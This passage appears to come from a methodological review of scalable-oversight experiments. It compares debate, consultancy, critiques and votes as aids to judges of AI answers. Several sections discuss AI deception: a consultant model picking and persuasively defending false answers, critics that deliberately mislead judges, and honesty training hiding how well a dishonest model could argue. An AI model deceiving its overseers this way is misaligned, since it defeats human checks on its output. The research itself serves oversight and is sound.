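Kenton and colleagues built their open versions entirely from existing sessions. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the consultant defended the answer it gave when asked directly. For open debate, they reused the debates and recorded which debater defended the expert model's preferred answer. The model chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the full-view text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

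When the consultant was assigned a side, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. When the consultant chose its side, judges were more accurate with consultancy on the hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. The debates were the same in both comparisons. The ranking changed because the researchers dropped the sessions in which the consultant argued against its own answer, which is the effect calculated above.

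When the expert model had chosen the wrong answer, judges still noticed far more often in open debate than in open consultancy. When it had chosen correctly, they were somewhat less accurate in debate. Overall accuracy gives most of the weight to the second effect, because the model is usually right. If it is right on 88% of questions, losing 3 points of accuracy on those lowers the overall score more than gaining 20 points on the rest raises it. For training, catching more errors is arguably worth the lower accuracy on correct answers, since the judge would otherwise be rewarding those errors.

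Kenton and colleagues also report that consultants were about equally convincing whether they had chosen the right or wrong answer. If a judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones and accepts 90% of the answers from a model that is right 88% of the time, the judge's verdicts are right 80.4% of the time, compared with 88% for accepting every answer.

Judges did worse when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the researchers had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because models choose wrongly on the harder questions. If so, assigned consultancy is too harsh because the consultant is wrong too often, but also too lenient because its errors are too easy to spot.

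Commenting on Kenton and colleagues' announcement of the paper, Roger said he was not surprised that open consultancy fails when the model is mistaken. He sees it as a way to find out what a model believes, and doesn't expect it to catch the model's mistakes. He would also score the trained consultant's choice. Kenton and colleagues score the judge's verdict because that is the feedback a model would receive in training. Roger's comments led Kenton and colleagues to look for bugs and correct their open-consultancy results.

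In 2026, Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline to avoid weakening the baseline with what they call "forced false advocacy". Debate still beat it in three of the five expert-judge pairs, by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points of macro-F1, and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a one-sided explanation helped judges recognise correct solutions but also made them more willing to accept incorrect ones.

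These results are better evidence for debate than a win over assigned consultancy, although one of the three gains, on programming problems, depends partly on the prompt. A simpler judge prompt raised the consultancy score and left the debate score almost unchanged, reducing the gap from 14.0 points to 7.3. The baseline's prompts therefore need as much work as those of the protocol under test.

### When people check an answer they could simply accept

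All the judges in these comparisons with open consultancy were models. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people in two studies. The questions had two options each and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and translation into Lojban, an invented language. A participant who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75%.

In the first study, 192 online workers each answered four questions. They gave a first guess, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Before the discussion, half of them also read model-written arguments for both answers, a setup similar to double consultancy or a one-round debate.

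The second study allowed much more thorough checking. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants read GPT-4's answer, knowing only that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten did the research without AI.

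| Condition | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the model's answer | 75% | 75% |
| Person without AI | 55%, no research | 73%, with online research |
| Person with open consultancy | 69% | 74% |
| Person with open consultancy and extra help | 73% | 73% |

Neither kind of extra help produced a significant overall gain. In the first study, people who only talked to the model did significantly worse than the model alone (p = 0.003). With arguments for both sides, the difference from the model was no longer significant, and people did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Kenton and colleagues found the same improvement with open debate, but also a loss on questions the model had got right, which did not occur here. However, the result here comes from an exploratory analysis. Also, in 20 of the 72 conversations where the participant ended up right although the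 model had been wrong when first asked, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

More worryingly, participants in the second study were more confident in GPT-4's answer after 20 minutes of research than before, even when it was wrong. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Some increase in confidence would be reasonable after a search that turned up no contradiction, and confidence did rise less for wrong answers than for right ones. Still, a check should not raise confidence in errors. The suggested research questions were not much help either. Domain experts reviewed those for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

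The conference version of this work, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), also offers a less favorable explanation for why people with a chat assistant beat both the assistant and people working alone in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly used fewer turns of conversation than those who didn't (4.52 on average against 5.60), and those who never consulted the model did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

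This strategy can score higher than either partner alone without any critical checking. A person who knows 30% of the answers and accepts the model's on the rest, where it is right 75% of the time, scores 82.5%. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The turn counts do not prove that participants used this strategy, because people may also talk longer about questions they find hard. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on the reading questions, where participants had little knowledge of their own to use.

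Recchia and colleagues argue from these results that tests of oversight protocols should consider open consultancy as a baseline, perhaps in Roger's stricter, trained form. Assigned consultancy makes trusting the model a poor strategy, but real supervisors will usually know that the model is mostly right, and will often know or be able to guess its answer before any protocol begins. In 2026, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. They had tried only two simple kinds of help, and say that their results provide little evidence about stronger protocols such as debate over several rounds.

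### The case against open consultancy

A researcher who had used the even split in earlier debate experiments defended it in a reply under Roger's post. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by accepting every answer. A judge can't do this in a debate between assigned sides, so comparing the two measures what the expert model knew without showing how much the judge learned from the protocol. A high starting accuracy also leaves less room for protocols to differ, so an effect is easier to detect when the judge starts from even odds. According to the same reply, the fair comparison for open consultancy is open debate, because a model trained to win debates would also learn to choose the answer it could best defend.

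Another reply disputed Roger's assumption that the truth is more convincing. A judge who is not a mathematician might find arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational equally plausible. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two arguments, which may reveal the flaw. In open consultancy, a deceptive model would choose the false answer whenever it was easier to argue convincingly, and it would persuade the judge every time. Assigned consultancy would at least force the model to defend the truth on half the questions.

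The strongest reason not to rely on open consultancy alone is that its good results depend on current models, which usually choose the right answer and have been trained to be honest. In the calculation above, consultancy scores 87.5% when the consultant is right 90% of the time. If a later model argued for the wrong answer on every question, the same judge would score 20%, and the researcher could not have predicted that drop from the first result. Kenton and colleagues add that honesty training may also make a model worse at arguing for a falsehood, so even assigned consultancy may not show how well a dishonest adviser could do.

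Roger accepted part of this criticism. He agreed that assigned consultancy is useful for researchers trying to make debate work, but maintained that anyone asking how to get reliable answers from an untrusted model should compare debate with the best alternative. He also agreed that debate will probably do better than open consultancy with very capable models, since much depends on how arguments respond to each other. However, he thinks it is unclear when and on which tasks this starts to matter.

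### Separating the second argument from the rebuttal

Comparing debate with either form of single consultancy can't show why debate helps, because debate differs from both in three ways. It adds a case for the other answer, lets the judge read both cases together and allows each side to reply. Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences in an experiment on 433 QuALITY questions. In what they call ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant sees the other's case.

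| Protocol | Judge accuracy | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | A case for each answer |
| Double consultancy | 75% | Reading both cases together |
| Debate | 77% | Replies to the other side |

Seven of the nine points between assigned consultancy and debate therefore required no exchange between the debaters. The other two may not come from the replies either, because the debaters had trained to win debates and the consultants to persuade a judge on their own, and debates without a second round were just as accurate. This small contribution from rebuttal was found with trained versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model even in 2024, on one hidden-text task. Stronger debaters may reply more usefully.

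Debate beating double consultancy is the best evidence that an exchange of arguments helps, provided that both use the same models. The comparison also controls for the extra computation that a second expert model uses.

### Which baseline suits which question

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Does the expert model's help improve the judge's verdicts at all? | The judge alone, or with only the proposed answer |
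| How much of a missing text does the protocol make up for? | The judge with the full text |
| How does the judge cope with an adviser who is as likely to mislead as to help? | Assigned consultancy |
| Does an opponent improve on an adviser who gives its own answer? | Open consultancy |
| Do replies add anything to hearing both sides? | Double consultancy |
| Is it worth having a judge? | Accepting every answer from the expert model |

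Using several of these baselines takes little extra work. Accepting every answer requires no sessions, because the experimenter already measured the expert model's accuracy when selecting the questions. If the experimenter runs consultancy once for each answer, the same sessions give scores for both assigned and ensembled consultancy. Filtering those sessions as Kenton and colleagues did also gives a score for open consultancy. That score is only approximate because the model was told which answer to defend and might have argued differently if it had chosen the answer itself. Double consultancy needs only a new verdict on the existing arguments, as long as the judge did not question the consultants during the sessions.

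Researchers should also report the judge's accuracy separately for questions the expert model got right and questions it got wrong. With these two numbers, a reader can work out the score for a consultant of any accuracy and see where the ranking changes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' agent score difference also avoids the choice of $q$, by measuring how much higher an expert model scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood.

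## Giving each protocol the same computation, turns and length

A debate uses two expert models and a consultancy uses one, so some of debate's advantage may come from the extra work rather than from the disagreement. The usual remedy is to give both protocols the same budget, but computation, turns and length are separate budgets, and making one equal often makes another unequal.

### Four budgets, counted for one question

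Expert-model computation covers everything the expert models read and write, including drafts that nobody else sees. The number of turns limits how often an expert can answer an objection. The judge's reading is the text the judge must read before giving a verdict. The fourth budget is the judge's effort, measured in minutes for a person, and for a model in reasoning tokens or the number of verdicts it gives before a program takes the majority.

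The table below counts computation, turns and length for an illustrative question about a hidden story of 7,000 tokens. The lengths follow Khan and colleagues, who capped a transcript at 900 words over three rounds and allowed a consultant 300 words per argument and each debater 150 words (about 200 tokens). The question and its two answers take 100 tokens. Each expert model rereads the story and the transcript before every turn. The critique protocol has one answer with reasons and one critique, at 200 tokens each. The judge asks no questions, which keeps the sums simple.

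| Protocol | Turns per expert | Expert-model calls | Tokens the experts read | Tokens the experts write | Tokens the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Consultancy | 3 | 3 | 22,500 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Debate | 3 | 6 | 45,000 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Answer and one critique | 1 | 2 | 14,400 | 400 | 500 |

Doubling the consultant's word limit makes the two protocols equal in how much the experts write and how much the judge reads, but the debate still needs twice as many calls, and its experts read twice as much. The experimenter could instead let the consultant speak six times at 200 tokens a turn. The consultant would then read 45,600 tokens, close to the debate's total. But if the judge can ask questions, the judge would get twice as many chances to question the consultant.

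The critique protocol can also use more computation. One answer with five independent critiques takes six calls, 43,600 tokens of reading and 1,200 of writing, and the judge again reads 1,300. This nearly matches the debate on everything except turns, because there are no replies. Comparing the two would be a good test of whether replies matter, although five critics may all make the same point.

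Direct answering has no expert model, so only the judge can use extra computation. More thinking hardly helps a judge who has not seen the story, but it might help a lot on a full-view task, where the judge sees all the material. On such a task, a debate that beats one quick answer from the judge may not beat a judge who can think for as many tokens as the debate used.

Transcripts also leave out discarded drafts. Khan and colleagues' debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument. At the lengths above, that is 96 drafts and 19,200 tokens per debate, of which the judge sees 1,200. Their consultants also had 16 drafts of each argument, so the extra drafting did not favour debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) describe choosing the best of four drafts only for debaters. If their consultants wrote only one draft of each argument, a three-round debate took 24 drafts and a consultancy took three.

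### What the same effort could buy as votes

Another way to match budgets is to spend the same extra effort on a simple method, such as asking more people and taking the majority answer. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) included this comparison in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They studied whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still.

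In this procedure, two people answer a question and show their reasoning. A critic compares the two answers and, unlike critics in most other protocols, must give an answer of their own. At the second level, another person reads the two original answers and two critiques of them, then gives their own answer. At the third level, the person also reads two of these second-level critiques.

Wen and colleagues count each contribution as one unit of effort. A critique takes three units because it needs two answers first. A critique of critiques takes five, and the third level takes seven. A critique of critiques can therefore be compared fairly with a majority vote among five people who each answered alone, or with a vote among three critiques of the same two answers, which also adds up to five units.

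The participants were 32 university graduates, most of them experienced data annotators. They worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, with up to 20 minutes per question at each stage.

| Questions | One answer | One critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among five answers | Vote among three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
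| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

On the civil service questions, a critique of critiques is 16.3 percentage points more accurate than a single answer, but only 2.3 points more accurate than a vote among five answers. On the mathematics questions, the same change of baseline reduces the gain from 24.3 points to 8.8. Averaged over the five sets, the gain is 16 points over a single answer and 4.5 over a baseline given the same effort. It is about 1.6 points over a vote among three critiques, so most of the benefit came from the first round of critiques.

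These remaining gains are small relative to the number of questions. One question in 64 is worth 1.6 points, so the lead is one or two questions on the civil service exam and five or six in mathematics. But critiques of critiques beat the vote among answers on all five sets, which makes it less likely that the whole effect is due to chance.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether the last critic was just counting the earlier opinions. A vote among the earlier answers and critiques would have scored 81.3% in mathematics and 82.8% on the civil service exam, below the critics' scores. They ran the third level on only two sets, English and mathematics. It scored 67.2% in English, compared with 63.3% for the best vote of equal effort, and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 91.2%.

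Counting every contribution as one unit is crude, but the recorded times support it. In mathematics, two answers, two critiques and one critique of critiques took about 74 minutes in total, while five separate answers took 73. On the civil service questions, the totals were 76 and 81 minutes. The vote was therefore not at a disadvantage in working time.

When AI models write everything except the last step of an oversight protocol, it may be better to match the time of the person who does that step than total effort, because that person's time is the scarce resource. On the civil service questions, a critique of critiques took that person 12.6 minutes, compared with 16.3 minutes for answering alone. Wen and colleagues tried this arrangement with answers and critiques from two Qwen2.5 models, on mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most of the participants. On the English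 questions, people scored 34.4% alone. With the smaller model's help, they scored 59.4% when they judged two answers and 67.2% when they judged two critiques. In ten of twelve comparisons, people's accuracy was higher than the average accuracy of the AI output they were judging.

This part of the study compares people with a single AI output. It lacks the control that made the first part convincing, a vote among several AI outputs, which would take no human time. The researchers also dropped questions that a model always or never got right, so the results apply only to questions the model answered inconsistently.

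When models did all the work, extra levels of critique mostly did not improve on the first answer. Given one right and one wrong answer, Qwen2.5 14B reached the right answer 55.5% of the time. It was right 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, and 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. A critic like this mostly follows its two sources when they agree, and a vote does that with less computation.

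### A second consultant as a compute control

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate's lead over open consultancy on programming problems came from extra computation. They added a second consultant, who wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the first. They conclude that doubling the computation does not close the gap to debate. They report macro-F1 differences of +0.021 (p = 0.24) for the pair with the larger models and −0.056 (p = 0.003) for the pair with the smaller ones.

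These are the differences between double and single consultancy, not between double consultancy and debate. With the larger models, one consultant scored 0.695 and two scored 0.717, while debate scored 0.833 on almost the same problems. Even if the second consultant added 0.056, the top of the confidence interval, debate would still be well ahead. With the smaller models, debate did no better than single consultancy, so there was no gap for a second consultant to close, and the result shows only that adding one can lower the score.

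Another problem is that the extra computation doubled the number of verdicts without adding scrutiny of the first solution, since each consultant brought its own solution and the judge gave a verdict on each, whereas debate's second model works on the solution under review. A closer match would have a second model write another defence of the same solution, or let the judge examine that solution twice and combine the verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy, with a single verdict per question, is also a better control.

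Elasky and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. On balance, it makes computation an unlikely explanation for the larger pair's lead, but they did not run it on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the question remains open there.

### More turns, more drafts, more thinking

Giving protocols unequal numbers of turns and drafts matters less if the extra ones don't affect accuracy. Kenton and colleagues tested several such settings one at a time in their 2024 grid of experiments.

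| Change | Effect on judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One round instead of three, in debate and consultancy | No significant effect |
| One draft per debate turn instead of the best of four | No substantial drop |
| Debaters speak in sequence instead of at the same time | No significant effect |
| Judge sees six worked examples first | No significant improvement |
| Judge reasons step by step before the verdict | Harmful or not significant |
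| Judge sees both orders of the answers | No significant effect |

The first two results make it less likely that debate beat consultancy through volume alone. But they come from models that were prompted, not trained, to debate, and Kenton and colleagues call both results mildly bad signs for debate. They had hoped that choosing the best draft would help, because it roughly imitates training with less computation. They add that trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds to attack their opponent's earlier arguments.

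In Khan and colleagues' experiments, which ran up to six rounds, the best number of rounds depended on the protocol. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and GPT-3.5 became clearly less accurate after that. With consultancy, accuracy rose with more rounds, possibly because judges who keep asking questions are less inclined to agree with the consultant. Giving every protocol three rounds makes the budget equal, but three is close to the best number for debate and below the best for consultancy. A comparison should also test each protocol at its own best number of rounds.

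Extra computation by the judge can also help one protocol more than another. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcript several times and took the majority verdict. Three votes raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points with debate, but voting lowered it by up to half a point with consultancy. Voting reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when a consultant consistently misleads the judge.

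The harm from step-by-step reasoning surprised Kenton and colleagues. They suspect that weaker judges relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning in the transcript. Current models reason at length by default, so this result may not carry over to them. Because of this result, though, the description of an experiment should include the judge's reasoning setting.

In Michael and colleagues' study, the penalty for extra rounds put a price on human effort. A judge who gives probability $p$ to the correct answer after continuing $t$ times scores

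$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

A judge who answers 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. On average, judges of human debates scored −0.89 and judges of human consultancies scored −1.24, so the consultancy judges would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start. Most of their verdicts were right, but confident errors greatly lower a logarithmic score, and the penalty for extra rounds took off up to 0.2 points. Because the score combines accuracy, confidence and time, the ranking depends on the penalty per round, which the researchers chose.

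### Length and quotations

A judge may prefer an argument just because it is longer. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament in which versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. Debaters with longer arguments earned higher ratings from a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The effect of length had made earlier results hard to interpret, because debaters who revised their arguments after criticism also wrote more.

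Asking a model for a certain length isn't enough, since Claude sometimes overshot by 70 words. Khan and colleagues asked for 100 words and had a program discard any argument outside the range of 70 to 150. Kenton and colleagues relied on the prompt alone, which asked both debaters and consultants for at most 150 words per turn. Over three rounds, that allows two debaters 900 words in total and a single consultant 450.

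This imbalance probably does not explain their result. Cutting debates to one round had no significant effect, even though a one-round debate has at most 300 words, fewer than a three-round consultancy. Khan and colleagues tested with human judges whether debate had been winning because its transcripts were longer. In a pilot with 16 questions and 318 verdicts, they doubled the consultants' word limit for the first time, and debate still did better. Across all their pilots and the main test, with arguments from 80 to 350 words long, people judging finished debates were right 86% to 92% of the time.

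Protocols with the same length limit may use different amounts of it. Michael and colleagues allowed 1,500 characters per round, of which the two debaters together used 1,319 on average and the consultants 1,004. They report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, but that figure is the ratio of rounds (2.7 to 4.0). Multiplying rounds by characters per round gives roughly 3,560 characters of expert text per debate and 4,020 per consultancy, so judges had about 89% as much expert text to read in a debate.

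When the judge cannot read the source text, quotations need their own limit. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 250 quoted characters per turn and a consultant 500. By the end of a session, judges had seen about 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies, so the imbalance did not favour debate. With only a word limit, the share of each speech that is quotation can vary. In Khan and colleagues' study, stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations than weaker debaters.

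### The order of the answers and the format of the output

Many model judges favour the answer in a particular position, either first or second. Suppose a judge that can't tell which answer is correct picks the first one 60% of the time. It will score 60% if the correct answer always comes first, but 50% if the order is random. Kenton and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues put the correct answer first whenever they used a single order. To correct for position bias, Khan and colleagues had every debate judged twice, with the positions swapped. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap, even though it was more than 98% confident.

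Kenton and colleagues found that judges often had a stronger position bias in debate than in other protocols, so a fixed order could distort the comparison between protocols as well as the scores. Running both orders reduced the variance slightly but left average accuracy about the same. They concluded that randomising the order is enough, which halves the number of judgements needed.

A more mundane problem produced one of the largest false effects in this literature. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a model clean data. One model proposes an output, a critic challenges it, and the first model revises it, with no separate judge. One task was to find the faulty cells in 100 tables. It was scored by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

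Working with a critic helped Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly by giving it another chance to produce output the scoring program could read. The model scored 0.078 alone and 0.388 with a critic, but 87 of its 100 solo outputs had scored zero because the program could not read them. With stricter format instructions, it scored 0.374 alone, and the critic's advantage fell from 0.310 to 0.014.

The explanation applies only to Gemini. Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 0.191 to 0.465 with a critic. To test whether the extra computation explained this gain, Parmar and colleagues had Claude answer five times and took the majority answer, which scored 0.176, slightly below a single attempt. The budgets were not fully matched, since the vote used 12,519 tokens per table and the debate used 28,558. But going from three votes to five had not helped, so doubling the number of votes would probably change little.

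The protocols being compared also need the same tools. On a different task, planning the steps to clean a data table, Claude scored 0.814 alone and 0.867 with a critic that could run code, once the first model accepted only criticism that cited evidence from the data. With the code tool but no separate critic, Claude scored 0.801. Without that last test, the gain could have come from the tool alone.

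### What to fix and what to report

Comparisons should first match protocols on the resource that will be scarce in use. When a person gives the verdict, that resource is usually the person's time, and some extra model computation is acceptable. When a model labels thousands of answers for training, total computation matters more, and the baseline to beat is a vote among verdicts that each take little computation. A length limit also matters in training, because a critic rewarded by a judge that favors long text will learn to write more.

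| Budget or setting | Hold equal | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-model computation | Drafts per argument, sampling settings, tools | Calls and tokens, including discarded drafts |
| Turns | Maximum number of rounds | Rounds used, and accuracy after each |
| Judge's reading | Words per transcript, enforced by a program | Words and quotations the judge saw |
| Judge's effort | Time limit, or reasoning setting and number of votes | Minutes or tokens per verdict |
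| Order and format | Random order, same instructions and retries | Position bias and share of unreadable outputs |

The proposed answer should also stay the same across protocols wherever they allow it. Elasky and colleagues reused each initial solution in their main debate and consultancy conditions, so neither condition could do better just because it happened to start with a better solution.

Since no single setting equalises everything, an experimenter can run the baseline twice, once with the same amount for the judge to read as in debate and once with the same total computation. In the token account above, the first run is the three-turn consultancy and the second is the six-turn one. If debate beats both, neither the amount the judge reads nor the total computation explains its lead on its own. If debate beats only the first, its extra computation or extra turns may explain the lead,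 and a third consultancy run with three turns and two drafts per turn would help to separate these explanations.

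## Adding critiques and decomposition to the comparison

Most experiments so far compare debate with consultancy or with a judge working alone. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* also reports that earlier researchers mainly measured how debate changed judge accuracy relative to an assigned consultant. Critiques and decomposition seldom appear in such tests, although either might help a judge as much as debate does, and a single critique uses fewer resources.

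### Why researchers tested them separately

Debate experiments usually start with a question and two answers, so researchers can easily count how often the judge picks the right one. Researchers developed critiques and decomposition mainly for open-ended work such as summaries and programs. A summary has no single wrong alternative, and it can have several flaws or none that matter. Studies of critiques therefore count the flaws that readers find, and studies of decomposition measure the time saved or the quality of the finished work. None of these measures shows how often a judge reaches the right verdict.

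Saunders and colleagues first tested critiques on a choice between two answers. Summaries have no answer key, so they used the combined opinion of five unassisted people as the standard. Critiques written by people brought a single judge significantly closer to that standard, but model-written critiques made a small difference that was within the noise. The test also needed much more labelling, so they dropped it and asked people to list flaws instead.

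They did not compare critiques with any other kind of help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) suggested that a single critique might be much weaker than consultancy or debate, but did not test this. Wen and colleagues scored the answers people gave after recursive critiques, but compared them with votes, not debate.

### One question for every protocol

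All five protocols can handle the question "Is this proposed answer correct?" Suppose the proposed answer is a program that should print the largest number in a list of integers. The program sets a running maximum to 0, updates it while going through the list, and prints the result. If every number is negative, it incorrectly prints 0.

| Protocol | What the judge reads besides the task and the program |
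|---|---|
| Direct answering | Nothing |
| Open consultancy | "The loop compares every number with the largest so far, so the result must be right." |
| Critique | "For the list −3, −5, the program prints 0 instead of −3." |
| Debate | The same objection, the reply that the task never mentions negative numbers, and the answer that it allows any whole number |
| Decomposition | Separate questions: Does the starting value suit every list? Does the loop reach every number? Does it update the maximum correctly? |

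In each case the judge accepts or rejects the program, and hidden tests show whether the verdict is right.

But the tests have to be reliable. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate judges accepted 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. In one task, the instructions implied a series of ten dates, but the test required nine. Their later audit, done largely by AI models, flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

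Mathematics problems with a single final number have a different drawback. In one of the researchers' pilot debates, the number was right but the proposer had not justified the main step. A judge who rejected the solution for that reason would be scored as wrong.

### Five pairs of models on code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues ran their main experiment on 976 problems from CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming tasks with improved tests, and on the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The expert model, called the proposer, wrote a solution. In debate, a critic (the same model in a different role) read the solution and declared whether it agreed. The two then wrote speeches simultaneously for two rounds. Neither could change its position, but both could win, so the critic had no reason to attack a solution it believed was right. In open consultancy, the main baseline, the proposer defended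 its solution alone.

The measure was macro-F1. F1 for correct solutions is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, $FP$ the number of wrong ones it accepts and $FN$ the number of correct ones it rejects. The same formula, with the roles reversed, gives F1 for wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 75% of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 75%. Its two F1 scores are 0.86 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

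The table shows how many problems each model solved alone and the change in macro-F1, in percentage points. The last column compares a judge who read the solution and the critic's opening statement with one who read only the solution.

| Expert model and judge | Task | Solved alone | Debate minus consultancy | One critique minus solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
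| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) |

Debate helped in three pairs, by about 7 to 16 points, counting the larger Qwen pair's result with the simpler judge prompt. In the other two pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only gains above roughly 3 to 5 points, so debate may have helped by less than that.

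Similar gains in macro-F1 can come from opposite changes in behaviour. In the larger Qwen pair, adding a critique to the solution reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong programs by 35.0 points and hardly changed its acceptance of correct ones. When Opus 4.5 was given only the solution, it rejected too many correct ones. Adding the critique raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33.3 points, but also raised its acceptance of wrong ones by 8.5 points. The Qwen result is much better for someone who mainly wants to avoid rewarding bad answers in training.

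### When the critic knows more and the judge checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is with the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims itself.

In all five pairs, the expert model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this advantage cannot explain why debate helped in only three. The pairs differed in how far the critic outperformed the judge. The published error counts imply that the critic's macro-F1 was about 12 to 19 points higher than the lone judge's in the three pairs with gains, but only 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pair. Elasky and colleagues describe the gpt-oss critic as slightly worse than its judge, but the counts imply that it was about 6 points behind.

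To study the judges' behaviour, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts using a questionnaire. One question was whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program or constructing a counterexample. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done such work.

| Expert model and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
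| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

Two debates show the difference. One problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and branch sizes that added up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that were too small for any such tree. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge mostly retraced the examples in the task and accepted the program. When a critic stated the true minimum, the judge recalculated it and came up with its own input, a three-node tree with a requested total of 3, when the smallest possible total is 5.

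In the other debate, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right output was 1. The critic named this input, but the gpt-oss-20B judge wrongly replied that the program handled it as a special case and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The drop in the gpt-oss row is far too large to be sampling error, which is about 10 to 13 points either way. The exact percentages are less certain, because no human checked the reviews and the reviewing model belongs to the same family as one of the judges. The drop did not reduce gpt-oss-20B's accuracy, which was about the same with debate as without it.

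Replacing the judge gives more direct evidence for the first condition. Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. With the solution alone, the new judge's macro-F1 was 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the original judge. Debate scores hardly changed, but debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. As the theory predicts, the judge that scored higher without the critic gained less from it.

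Even so, five pairs cannot establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues present the condition as a hypothesis. A random ranking of five pairs would put the two failures at the bottom one time in ten, and the researchers considered several possible explanations, which makes a chance match more likely. The two conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough on its own. Some of the correlation is also built in, because a judge's low score with the solution alone increases both the critic's lead and the room for improvement.

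The judge should also have to beat the simpler rule of always adopting the critic's opinion. In the three pairs with gains, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so this rule would have worked about as well. A judge could still be useful as a check on a deliberately misleading critic, which would succeed every time under this rule. But the critics in these experiments were meant to be accurate, so the results provide little evidence about how well the judges would resist a misleading one.

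### One critique instead of a debate

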